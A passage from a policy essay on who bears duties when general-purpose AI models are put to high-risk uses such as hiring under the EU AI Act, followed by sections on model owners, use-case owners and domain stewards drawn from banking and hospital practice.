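CERRE notes that the Act doesn't appear to require a company that changes a system's purpose to notify the original provider. The company would have to take the initiative, because a provider with thousands of customers may be unable to monitor what they all do, and so may not know that it owes any of them help.

However, the first provider owes no help if it has clearly specified that customers are not to change its system into a high-risk one. The amendment left this exception in place. In *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), the law firm CMS lists stronger cooperation duties among the changes, but customers benefit from them only if their provider hasn't used the exception.

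If the assistant's provider had ruled out high-risk uses, the company in the example would have all the provider's duties but no right under Article 25(2) to the documents, the known failures or the testing access. It could still test the assistant on old applications, but it couldn't find out how the provider had selected and checked the training data or whether other customers had reported the same fault. A compliance officer would probably conclude that the company couldn't meet its duties and should stop using the assistant this way.

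That may be the right result. The provider warned its customers, and it would be strange if a company could ignore the warning and then demand the provider's test reports. For a company that reads the terms, the exclusion works as a ban. But the recruiters in the hiring case never read them, so their company would have duties it didn't know about and couldn't perform, and the applicants would be less protected than if the provider had said nothing.

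The drafting is also slightly odd. Under the exception, none of Article 25(2) applies. Taken literally, that includes the sentence that releases the first provider from its role, so a provider that had excluded high-risk uses would be worse off than one that hadn't. This can hardly be the intention, because the exception goes on to mention only the duty to cooperate and hand over documentation.

It also isn't settled how clear an exclusion has to be. A provider can easily add one on page 30 of its terms of service, where readers are likely to miss it. CERRE asks where providers should put the exclusion and whether they also need technical safeguards to back it up.

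### If the assistant was high-risk all along

Article 25(1)(c) transfers the provider's duties only if somebody changes the system's purpose. Under the draft classification guidelines, an assistant advertised for almost anything is already high-risk. A company that uses such an assistant to rank applicants doesn't change its purpose, so the company remains a deployer and the firm that sold the assistant keeps the provider's duties.

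So the way the first provider describes its product determines both who has the duties and whether anyone gets help with them:

| How the first provider presented the assistant | High-risk from the start, under the draft? | Who has the provider's duties when the company ranks applicants | Help owed under Article 25(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every kind of office work | Yes | First provider | None, because it hasn't been replaced |
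| Excludes hiring in its terms but promotes it in advertisements | Yes | First provider | None, for the same reason |
| For emails and meeting notes only, with no mention of high-risk uses | Probably not | Company | Documentation, known failures and testing access |
| Rules out high-risk uses clearly in all its materials | No | Company | None |

The new provider gets help in only one of these situations, and few general-purpose assistants are in it, because their providers seldom limit them to two or three tasks. If the draft becomes final unchanged, the provider of a general assistant will have to clearly exclude high-risk uses to avoid the high-risk duties. Doing so will also free it from having to help customers who use the assistant for those purposes anyway. The help in the July amendment would then matter mainly to companies that rebrand or modify systems that are already high-risk,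 such as the retailer with its hiring tool.

Article 25(1)(c) gives some reason to doubt the draft's reading. It expressly mentions general-purpose systems that aren't high-risk, so the legislators evidently expected customers to change the purpose of such systems. It would be surprising if they had meant those customers to almost never get help. But the draft's reading doesn't make the provision meaningless, because it would still cover a customer that ignored an exclusion.

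The draft's approach could also improve the market. Providers would have to either support hiring properly or keep their products out of it, and companies that wanted AI for hiring would know which products to buy. The approach would do less for applicants at companies whose staff gradually start using a product for hiring even though its provider excludes that use.

### Whether a contract can fill the gap

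Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk uses, so a company left without help under Article 25(2) might try to claim it under Article 25(4) instead. CERRE considers it unclear whether such a claim would succeed.

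The answer may depend on how the company uses the general assistant. If the company built its own hiring tool with the assistant as one component, the assistant's provider looks like the kind of supplier that Article 25(4) describes. If recruiters just type into the assistant, the assistant is the whole system, and its provider is harder to describe as a third party supplying a part.

Schnurr would limit the provision further, so that a supplier has these duties only if it has a direct contract with the new provider concerning the high-risk system. A clear exclusion would be evidence that no such contract exists, but it wouldn't protect a supplier that had marketed its product for high-risk uses or knowingly accepted them. The hiring company's ordinary office licence probably wouldn't trigger these duties, because it isn't a contract about hiring.

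His reason is that the stricter rules could otherwise apply to firms that don't know they are involved. For example, an agent ranking applicants might consult a search engine without the search company ever knowing. This is a convincing reason to excuse the search company, but a less convincing one to excuse a large AI provider that can learn from its own usage data that customers rank applicants with its assistant.

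Suppliers may also lack the necessary information. Microsoft's Copilot uses models from OpenAI, so a customer may have a contract with Microsoft but not with OpenAI. Schnurr recommends that each firm obtain information from its own supplier and pass it along the chain. However, Article 25(4) covers only agreements with the provider of the high-risk system and largely leaves open what firms further up the chain owe each other.

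If a company does get an agreement, Schnurr suggests that it should require the supplier to disclose the risks it has identified, the scope of its tests, how performance varies between contexts, and updates that could change the results. The supplier could give especially sensitive material to a regulator or a trusted third party instead, though the Act would need further guidance or contract terms to make this work. The company could demand only the information it needed for a particular duty.

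Bargaining power will probably matter more than any of this. A bank with 50,000 licences can probably negotiate terms that cover hiring, while a firm with 40 will get the standard contract. The EU's AI Office may publish template contract terms, but they would be voluntary. A written agreement can fill the gap for a company that knows it is entering a high-risk domain and has a supplier willing to help, but it can't do much for a company that finds out afterwards.

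### Four cases

CERRE examines several uses of a general-purpose system, four of which show where these rules are clear and where they are not.

A company builds a CV-ranking tool by connecting its own software to a general-purpose AI system. The software sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. CERRE concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c). It would probably be a provider even if the general-purpose system was already high-risk, because it has developed its own system and put it into use. The company is the obvious party to assess the tool because it decided to build it and knows what it is for, and Article 25(4) gives it a reasonable claim to its supplier's help.

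**An all-staff assistant.** Here a company licenses a general assistant for all its staff. The HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills and experience systematically. CERRE finds it unclear whether this is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold could turn a great many deployers into providers.

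The recruiters in the hiring case went further, since their assistant did the ranking. If the assistant was meant for all kinds of office work, then under the draft guidelines the firm that sold it would have the provider's duties, and the recruiters' company would have to oversee the system and inform applicants. If the provider had excluded hiring, somebody at the company must have changed the purpose, and it is hard to say who or when. One recruiter's experiment seems too little to count as a change of purpose, but a shared prompt that the whole team uses every week with the manager's knowledge seems enough. CERRE asks for guidance on this kind of gradual change through the everyday actions of staff.

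A threshold based only on what managers knew would reward them for not asking, so it would also have to cover what they could easily have found out.

University teachers use a general assistant to write exam exercises from their course materials and to produce sample solutions, then mark the students' answers by hand against those solutions. Scoring exams is one of the European Commission's standard examples of a high-risk use. Writing questions isn't scoring, but producing sample solutions is closer to it, because a student with the right answer loses marks if the assistant gets a solution wrong and the teacher doesn't notice.

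The system could still be high-risk even though the teacher does the marking, because human involvement doesn't take a system out of that class. The university would have a better argument that the system's work is only preparatory. Article 6(3) lets a provider classify a system as not high-risk if it performs a preparatory task and poses no significant risk. That argument is strong for the exercises but weaker for a solution that teachers copy straight into the marking scheme.

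In the last case, the provider enables a general system to plan and use outside tools. The system then does work that contributes to a high-risk purpose, although no operator deployed it for that. The agent that has to fill five interview slots from twenty applicants is an example. CERRE concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is "not well-suited" to such systems.

The provision is hard to apply here because it requires a person or organisation to have changed the purpose. The employee asked for help with a calendar, the company bought a general assistant, and the agent has no legal duties. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines extend their rule on linked actions to agents. It is less clear that the rule covers an agent that chose applicants as one step in an ordinary errand. If the provider had excluded hiring and the company had never decided to use the assistant for it, nobody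 might have the provider's duties.

The July amendment contains a different kind of rule that could deal with this. It bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the ban covers both systems intended to generate such material and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly do so, if the provider hasn't taken reasonable safety measures against it. Deployers break the ban only if they use a system to generate such material on purpose.

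A similar rule for agents would make providers answer for their agents' foreseeable drift into hiring, perhaps by having the agent stop and ask before choosing between people. This rule would be harder to write, since nobody wants to ban shortlists and a safeguard would have to distinguish careful from careless use. But it would at least place the duty on the provider, which decided when the agent should stop.

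### An employee who breaks the rules

Many employees admit to using AI in ways their employer prohibits, so it matters whether the employer is still the deployer when they do. That depends on the word "authority", which the Act uses in its definition of a deployer ("under its authority") but doesn't define. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* reproduces the definition.

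If "authority" in the Act's definition of a deployer meant permission, a company could escape its duties by banning AI in hiring, yet still benefit from shortlists its recruiters made with it. If it meant the power to direct the work, the company would remain the deployer, because a recruiter who used AI would be doing her job, with the company's applicants and for its benefit. The second reading fits the purpose of Article 26 much better, since it is the company that can assign a competent overseer or suspend the use. That reading could still be harsh on an employer that had banned the practice, trained its staff and checked for violations, if one recruiter hid her use of AI by doing it on her own phone.

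In that case she might be the deployer herself, because the definition includes individuals and she wasn't using the system for personal purposes. But she couldn't realistically inform the workers' representatives or keep a proper record for the authorities, and giving her those duties would help the applicant very little.

In the original hiring case, the recruiters were using the assistant under the company's authority on either reading, because the company gave it to them and had no rule against ranking applicants with it.

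A recruiter's secret breach of company orders should not be enough to make the company a provider. A deployer has to supervise a system that its staff use, while a provider has to assess and document it. Article 25(1)(c) requires the company to have changed the system's purpose, and a recruiter acting against orders hasn't obviously done that on the company's behalf. If her manager discovers the practice and lets it continue, the company has a much weaker excuse.

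### Fine-tuning and the one-third guide

A company can also become the provider of a general-purpose model by changing the model itself. As a guide, the European Commission says this happens only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes and the new training data.

Very few customers will come close. Suppose that a company fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, on 6,000 examples of about 500 tokens (word fragments) each. That is 3 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

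6 × 100 billion × 3 million = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

If the original took 10²⁵ operations, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is almost two million times what the company used.

The guide is easy to apply and spares small firms a lot of paperwork. But the amount of computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed, as Betley's experiment with insecure code showed. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose a better test that combines a computing threshold with a structured assessment of whether the change creates new risks or worsens existing ones. This would catch more of the dangerous changes, but it would be less predictable, because two firms could make the same change and judge its risks differently.

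The guide also applies only to models, so a company far below the threshold can still become the provider of a high-risk system by using its fine-tuned model for hiring.

### Domains outside the lists

None of this applies if the domain isn't high-risk. If an assistant drafts a bad supply contract or gives a shopkeeper wrong tax advice, the company that deployed it hasn't changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so the company doesn't become a provider. It also has no duties under Article 26 and no right to its supplier's help under Article 25.

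A few general duties remain. Transparency rules under Article 50 have applied since August 2026, according to COBALT. Schnurr points out that a provider with reason to believe its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the authorities, whether or not the system is high-risk. Before the July amendment, providers and deployers also had to ensure that their staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. They now need only take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

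For uses outside the Act's high-risk lists, a company has to rely on other law and its own rules. The lists are deliberately short, and requiring a conformity assessment for every contract would be excessive. Health questions are an awkward case, though, because a system sold for diagnosis may be high-risk as a medical device, while a general assistant that gives an employee the same answer about her chest pain may not be.

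### Having the duty but not the evidence

A party with a clear legal duty may still be unable to carry it out. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, a November 2026 IAPP article by Ana Jankov and Dominic Piernot, argues that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't have the evidence. Business software commonly records what went into an AI service and what came out, but often not the model version, full prompt, settings or retrieved documents.

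If the applicant challenges her rejection seven months later, the company may have her CV and the ranking, but the provider may have replaced the model twice by then. If the company runs the same request again and she ranks near the top, it can't tell whether the old model was biased, the new one is better, or the result varies from one run to the next.

The Act requires providers and deployers of a high-risk system to keep only the logs they control. Schnurr notes that a firm using a model through an online connection typically cannot access the supplier's logs. The company could therefore keep every log the law requires and still be unable to explain the ranking. A deployer may also delete its logs after six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires keeping them longer.

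Hacker and Holweg would have the provider test the original model in general conditions and document the results, and have the customer test its own version in the setting where it will be used. They also recommend keeping a copy of the original model. If a harmful answer appears only in the customised version, the customer's changes are the likely cause.

This is a sensible way to investigate a chatbot that a company has fine-tuned. It would reveal less about the recruiters' assistant, which nobody had customised and which only the company could test on its own vacancies. The company also needs the provider to keep old versions of the model available, or to tell it when the version changes. It could ask for both in its contract. If the product displays the model's version, the company could also record it with each shortlist.

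### Who will settle the open questions

In December 2025, the Commission announced that it would develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026 (MLex, *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says*, 2025). According to its May 2026 draft on high-risk systems, separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation and will explain in more detail when a deployer becomes a provider. The Article 25 guidelines don't appear to have come out by early December 2026.

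Companies have a year until the hiring rules apply. Some systems may have longer, because the European Commission's draft also describes an exemption for high-risk systems that were on the market before the rules were originally due to start. The exemption ends when a system's design changes significantly, so an assistant that gets new features every few months may not keep it for long.

The two parties in the hiring case would also answer to different authorities. Under the July amendment, the EU's AI Office generally supervises a provider that makes both the model and the system, while national authorities supervise customers outside the provider's group. If the AI Office and a national authority disagreed about whether the company had changed the assistant's purpose, each could conclude that the provider's duties fell on the firm the other supervises.

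## Naming a model owner

A company still has to decide which of its people does the work, whether the AI Act makes it the provider or only the deployer. One proposal is to name a model owner, who answers for a model for as long as the organisation uses it. Banks have the most practice with this role, because American supervisors expected them to fill it for 15 years.

### How banks divided the work

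In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, usually known as SR 11-7. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how much losses could coincide. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, attributes the losses partly to a lack of independent challenge to those models.

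A model, for these purposes, turned data into a number, such as the chance that a borrower would default. The guidance separated owning a model from building, using and checking it. For a model that scores credit card applicants, a bank might have divided the jobs like this:

| Job | Who might do it | What the job involved |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | The head of card lending | Answering for the model's use and performance, and making sure it went through checking and approval |
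| Developer | The bank's statisticians | Building and testing the model for a stated purpose, and writing down its limits |
| User | Lending staff | Using the scores within those limits and reporting odd results |
| Validator | A team that neither built nor used the model | Checking its design, data and results, and challenging the owner |

The owner usually worked in the part of the bank that made money from the model. The person who benefited therefore had to answer for the results, but she also had a reason to overlook the model's faults, so the bank needed separate validators. According to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the old and new guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator wouldn't have been much use if her bonus depended on card sales or if the head of card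 lending could ignore her.

The bank approved each model for a stated use, and its inventory recorded that use, how staff actually used the model, and any restrictions. The 2011 guidance listed two main sources of model risk, errors in the model and use of a sound model for the wrong purpose. If the head of card lending wanted to score small-business loans with a model approved for another use, she would have learned little from the original checks about whether it would work.

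For models that did one job, this was a fairly complete answer to the problem of unscoped domains, but banks could still get it wrong. Rehan Kausar, a consultant to banks, describes a typical failure in *AI Governance Roles* (2026). Six departments work on a loan-approval model, and the validators check it on the population it learned from. A committee then approves it for lending to groups on which nobody has tested it. Every department has done its work, but none was responsible for comparing the approval with the test. Kausar names no bank, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

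### A manager the regulator can fine

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has its own model risk principles, SS1/23. They took effect in May 2024 for banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. Each model still has an owner, but the PRA also expects the bank to give a senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk.

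Britain's senior managers regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, makes this a serious appointment. Banks must give the regulators a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If a bank breaks a rule in one manager's area, the regulators can fine her or ban her from the industry, but they have to show that she didn't take the steps that someone in her position could reasonably have taken. An American model owner, by contrast, answered mainly to her employer.

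In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many couldn't get into their accounts. The PRA found that Abarca hadn't made sure TSB got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. He didn't run the supplier, but he could have asked harder questions before the bank went ahead. A manager who accepts an AI provider's general assurances about an assistant is in a similar position, though few such managers work in an industry where a regulator can fine them personally.

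SS1/23 also defines a model more broadly than the American guidance did, to include systems with qualitative outputs. The definition could therefore cover a language model's written answer as well as a credit score. One senior manager can't follow what staff do with every model, so the bank still needs people closer to the work.

### What American regulators changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance with a much shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The new text drops the term "model owner", as the consultancy Patomak notes in *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, but the agencies still consider it good practice to specify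 which individuals are responsible for the main activities in a model's life. They also kept the warning about new uses, and say that a bank that extends a model beyond its original application should consider further analysis of the new use and review its controls.

However, this guidance does not cover general-purpose models. In a footnote, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must rely on their ordinary risk management for those. Supervisors will not criticise a bank for ignoring the guidance altogether, but they can still act if poor model management leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe banking.

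Regulators had a good reason to exclude general-purpose models, because validation methods designed for a credit score don't transfer easily to an assistant that drafts letters. American Banker's contributor thinks they were right to remove rules that didn't fit, but criticizes them for putting nothing in their place. A bank now has much less official advice on who should look after its office assistant than on who should look after its credit-scoring model, even though it has had people looking after the credit-scoring model for years and may have nobody looking after the assistant.

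The OCC wrote in *Model Risk Management* (2026), its bulletin announcing the change, that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future", covering banks' use of generative and agentic AI in particular. In July, the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. The agencies don't appear to have issued it by early December.

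In the meantime, on 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its bank examiners on "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI, following a recent executive order. The framework deals mainly with generative and agentic AI. The OCC judges each use by what could go wrong, and observes that a simple agent with authority to start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

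According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's framework says a bank's board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and use-case owners. A use-case owner is a named person who answers for one use of a model. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no expectations for banks, so a bank with no such owners hasn't broken any rule. But an examiner who has read the framework will probably ask the bank who its use-case owners are.

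The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, consulted in June on 12 practices for financial firms that adopt AI. The final list came out in October, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). The consultation version, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), advises firms to define clear responsibilities throughout the organisation, assess the risks of each use at the start and again later, and manage the risks of relying on outside suppliers. The FSB calls the practices a menu, and they are not binding. Still, for a general assistant, the advice to assess each use is more helpful than approving the model once.

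### Why one owner can't cover a general assistant

The head of card lending can reasonably own a credit-scoring model. The model does one job, in a field where she has spent her career. The bank knows what the model should predict, so its validators can compare the scores with what borrowers later did. If her own statisticians built the model, it also changes only when the bank decides to change it.

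A general assistant has none of these advantages. A company might give it to lawyers, recruiters and warehouse managers, and a statement of purpose broad enough to cover them all, such as "helps with office work", would be too vague to tell validators what to test. The vendor also decides when to update the model, which can put the company's tests out of date. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that banks may not get a vendor's code, data or methods, but still considers it good practice to check that the vendor's model remains fit for purpose. That check is harder for a model with many purposes than for a model with one.

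A model owner also could not know enough about every field in which the model is used. She would have to recognise a bad indemnity clause, an unfair shortlist and dangerous advice about medication. An owner from IT might recognise none of these. She would be poor at catching errors that look plausible, because spotting them takes knowledge of the field.

Agents make a model owner's job even harder. A contributor to American Banker notes that the 2011 guidance governed individual models, while several agents may work on one business process, each using the previous one's output. Each agent's owner could truthfully report that her agent did its part correctly, even if the process as a whole failed.

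The company still needs a model owner to know which version it is using, read the provider's warnings, negotiate for logs and advance notice of updates, and withdraw the product if it develops a serious fault. These tasks are the same whichever department is using the assistant, so it would be wasteful for ten departments to do them separately. The model owner can answer for these tasks, but she shouldn't have to answer for whether a shortlist was fair.

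### An owner for each use, and one for the rest

The obvious fix is to keep the model owner for the product and add a use-case owner for each use. A senior lawyer would own contract drafting, and the HR manager would own shortlisting. Each would decide whether to allow the use, arrange a test on the organisation's own work, set the conditions and stop the use if the results were bad.

Each owner might write a short record, which could fit on one page, using Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework as a guide. It would cover what the system is for and not for, who may use it, what data and systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. For recruitment, the record might allow recruiters to summarise applications with the assistant but not to rank them, and suspend even that use after a new model version until someone had repeated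 the test.

Australia's government already requires its agencies to do something similar. Under the second version of its *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, which took effect in December 2025, agencies must name an accountable owner for each use of AI within the policy's scope and keep an internal register of those uses. The policy excludes low-risk uses. Each agency must also have an accountable official for the policy as a whole. The policy gave agencies time to comply, so it is too early to know how well it works.

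A threshold of this kind is essential because if each of the thousands of custom ChatGPT versions at the bank BBVA needed an owner and a test, people would stop making them or stop reporting them. Many of those versions presumably do much the same few jobs, so it makes more sense to register each job rather than each version, and only when the job could affect someone's employment, health, money or legal rights.

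But a register would have missed the recruiters' shortlists, because nobody thought of them as a new use. So the organisation also needs a default owner, who answers for every use that should be on the register but isn't.

The choice of default owner affects whether people register anything. If the company chose the head of IT, the HR manager would have a good reason to leave the shortlists off the register, because registering them would make her answerable for them instead of IT. If the default owner is the manager of whichever team is using the assistant, the HR manager has to answer for the shortlists either way, and registering them at least gets her some help with the testing. Contract scholars have a similar idea, the "penalty default", which Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner described in 1989 as a fallback rule unattractive enough to make people disclose what they know.

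The remaining uses belong to no team. If an agent working on a calendar ends up choosing whom to interview, the default owner could be the manager of the employee who gave it the task. If the company runs an agent across several departments with no employee in charge of it, the default owner should be the executive who approved it, since nobody else agreed to its use. That executive can name somebody else before the agent starts work.

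### Risk owners inside the provider

The EU code of practice divides responsibility for systemic risk within an AI provider into four parts, much as banks do. In a bank-like arrangement, a committee of the board would oversee how the company handles these risks. The head of research or of product might own the risks, which means managing those that come from their models and responding to serious incidents. A chief risk officer, who doesn't also run research or product development, would support and monitor the owners. Internal auditors and outside assessors would provide assurance that the arrangement works.

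The European Commission's report on this part of the code explains that providers must describe in their safety frameworks how they allocate responsibility. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power to do the job. The second requirement would improve arrangements at many companies, where model owners often get the title without these resources.

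These risk owners deal with dangers such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. They don't deal with one company's hiring shortlists, which is arguably right, because people watching for catastrophes have little time for ordinary recruitment. Errors in ordinary domains can still add up if thousands of employers make shortlists with the same model. A provider could reasonably appoint an owner for its model's performance in recruitment, at least if it advertises the model to recruiters, but the code doesn't require one.

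### The hiring case with an owner

Suppose first that the hiring company had appointed only a model owner, its head of workplace software. She knows the contract and the security settings, and she decides who gets a licence. If she looks at usage records, she may notice that the recruiters paste in many CVs. She couldn't judge the rankings herself, but she could ask the HR manager about the practice or ban it, which would also stop the harmless summaries. If she never looks at the records, or the product doesn't provide them, the applicant still loses her interview.

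How well a use-case owner works depends largely on whether anyone registers the use. If the HR manager registers shortlisting before it starts, she has to run the assistant on last year's applications and have someone read a sample of those it ranked lowest. She might find that it marks down people with gaps in their employment and decide to use it only for summaries. If it does well, she could allow shortlisting with regular checks. Either way, someone who understands hiring has made a decision that the company can explain to the applicant.

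In fact, nobody registered anything. Under the default rule, the HR manager would still own the shortlists, so she would have a reason to ask her team every few months what they were doing with the assistant. She would probably find out within one or two rounds of hiring. That may be too late for the first applicant, but the company could reopen her application, and the discovery would protect most later applicants.

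The HR manager would still depend on the model owner to tell her about a new version, and on the provider to fix a fault in the model. If a company appointed use-case owners but no model owner, its departments would discover the same fault one at a time.

### The owner as scapegoat

An employer could also name an owner just to have someone to blame. It could give the HR manager the role with no budget for testing, keep her target of filling vacancies in three weeks, and dismiss her when the shortlists reach the newspapers. She would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system she had little control over. She would be worse off than the recruiter, because the company would have her signature.

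Kausar wants one named person to be accountable for every important system, since a committee can't be "on the hook" when something fails. He accepts that this person also needs authority to act and the support of senior executives. But in his scheme, the accountable person changes from stage to stage. It is the business sponsor when the company approves a use, the head of data governance while it prepares the data, the head of model risk during development, and the business owner once the system is running. An organisation could easily lose track of who is accountable at the handovers, where he thinks most failures occur.

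The better reply to the objection is to make the owner's responsibility depend on her power. She should be able to suspend the use without anyone's permission, see the provider's warnings and the usage records, and get the time and money for a proper test. She should also be able to refuse the role if she lacks any of these. If she asks in writing for a test and her director refuses, the director has taken over that decision and should answer for it.

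The British standard of reasonable steps is similar, because it depends on what someone in that position could have done. It would be harsh to punish an HR manager for a fault that only the provider could have found, but reasonable to punish her for never reading an application from the bottom of the pile. The standard protects her only if whoever applies it is fair, and outside finance that is usually her employer, which has its own reasons to blame her. Written records help, as does an appeal to someone outside her chain of command.

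Fear of blame can also make owners too cautious. An owner who answers for harm but not for the useful work she prevents will be tempted to ban everything, and her staff may then go back to their personal accounts. Her employer should therefore ask her to account for the uses she refused as well as those she allowed.

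## Appointing AI stewards for each domain

An HR manager who is responsible for her team's AI shortlists has vacancies to fill and little time to test software. An AI steward who knows hiring could do much of the testing, monitor the software and advise her. She would still make the decisions and answer for the results.

### From customer records to antibiotics

Companies had stewards for data long before anyone proposed them for AI. A data steward typically works in a business department and looks after one kind of record, such as customer accounts. She decides what counts as an active customer, checks for duplicates and tells colleagues which figures they can trust. A more senior data owner decides who may use the records. The steward often can't give orders, so her influence depends on knowing the records better than anyone else.

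Eaneff, Obermeyer and Butte (2020), in *The Case for Algorithmic Stewardship for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, proposed that health systems oversee AI through programmes modelled on antibiotic stewardship committees. Hospitals have those committees because each use of a powerful antibiotic makes resistant bacteria a little more likely. The committee's specialists review prescriptions and may suggest a different drug, which the doctor can refuse. For a few drugs, many hospitals require approval first. A steward can therefore advise on most uses and require approval for the riskiest.

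The programmes would check that AI is safe, effective and fair, and that it benefits diverse groups of patients. However, the article defines algorithms as instructions for "specific tasks", and a committee can review tools like that one at a time. *Algor-Ethics in Diabetes Care* likewise suggests that eye specialists, data scientists and others regularly audit software that screens for diabetic eye disease. A general assistant doesn't come with a list of tasks, so its steward must first find out what people use it for.

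### What a steward does, and what she needs permission for

For hiring, the work might look like this:

| Step | What the HR steward does | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Find out how people use the model | Watches recruiters work and looks at usage records | Access to the records |
| Set the domain's standard | Drafts rules for a fair shortlist | The owner's agreement to adopt them |
| Test on local cases | Compares the assistant's rankings with experienced recruiters' judgement | Time, and permission to use old applications |
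| Watch the results | Reads some of the low-ranked applications in each round | Access to applications and shortlists |
| Restrict or stop a use | Suspends ranking if it goes wrong | Formal power to suspend it |

A steward should set the standard for an AI model before testing it. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a review of hospital frameworks, recommends studying the current standard of care before adopting AI and stating what the tool should achieve. In hiring, for example, recruiters also reject good applicants, and a steward who doesn't know how often they do so can't tell whether an AI assistant is worse.

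Tests also have to be local. The University of Cambridge's AI initiative, ai@cam (2026), suggests that healthcare institutions ask whether a system is being used safely "here, by these people, for this purpose".

Results are harder to monitor when the people affected can't see the AI. Duke-Margolis (2026), a health policy institute, points out that patients and families are often the first to notice harm in hospitals, but much clinical AI is invisible to them. Job applicants have the same problem, so the steward can't rely on complaints.

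She also has to read more applications than one might expect. Suppose one in 20 unread applications deserved an interview. If she reads ten at random, her chance of finding at least one of these is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. She would have to read 45 to raise it to 90%.

Most of this work requires access and time rather than authority. Restricting or stopping a use does require authority, because it overrides a colleague's decision. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper by a surgeons' society, proposes a chief health AI officer who would vet a hospital's AI tools, monitor them and perhaps phase out the poor ones. It also proposes that staff nearer the patient check how clinicians use the tools, much as clinical pharmacists check drugs on a ward. An HR steward is more like the pharmacist than the chief officer. She could reasonably be allowed to suspend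 a use for two weeks, after which the owner would have to decide in writing what to do about it.

### Hospital committees

Some hospitals already have a version of an AI steward. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes a large health system's committee for AI that is meant to improve care. An ethics board and research leaders oversee AI used in research, and the committee works with the board to make sure every tool gets oversight from one or the other. The committee's oversight grew with the number of tools, and its members write that they probably couldn't have justified it before the health system had several. A company with one or two uses of AI may therefore struggle to justify a steward.

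*A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a committee more like a domain steward. Radiologists and IT staff sit on it, under the head of radiology and the chief information officer. The committee approved a system for running AI on scans and chose to try it first on detecting fatty livers, so it had formal authority as well as knowledge of the field.

Both accounts come from people involved in the work. They are good evidence that a hospital can set up such a committee, but weak evidence that patients are safer because of it. Showing a safety benefit would require a comparison with similar hospitals that have no committee.

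### England's clinical safety officers

England's National Health Service (NHS) has had standards for managing the clinical risks of software since 2009, one for manufacturers (DCB0129) and one for the organisations that use their products (DCB0160). Each requires a clinical safety officer. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer must be a senior clinician with a current professional registration and training in clinical risk. The officer may run workshops on what could go wrong, keep a log of hazards and judge the evidence that they are under control.

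A manufacturer can reuse its assessment for every customer, but each hospital has to assess the product in its own setting, even if another hospital has already done so. This arrangement would suit general-purpose models well because their behaviour depends heavily on who uses them and for what.

Most organisations lack the paperwork to show that they do this. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations. Those that gave figures reported 14,747 deployments of digital tools. Of the tools with assurance data, 17.3% had documented assessments under both standards and 70.1% had none.

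These figures cover digital health tools of every kind, and a tool without paperwork may still be safe. Two of the researchers hold posts at Curistica, a company one of them founded, according to Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*. They also do commercial work in this field, so they have some interest in the problem being taken seriously. But the figures came from the NHS organisations themselves.

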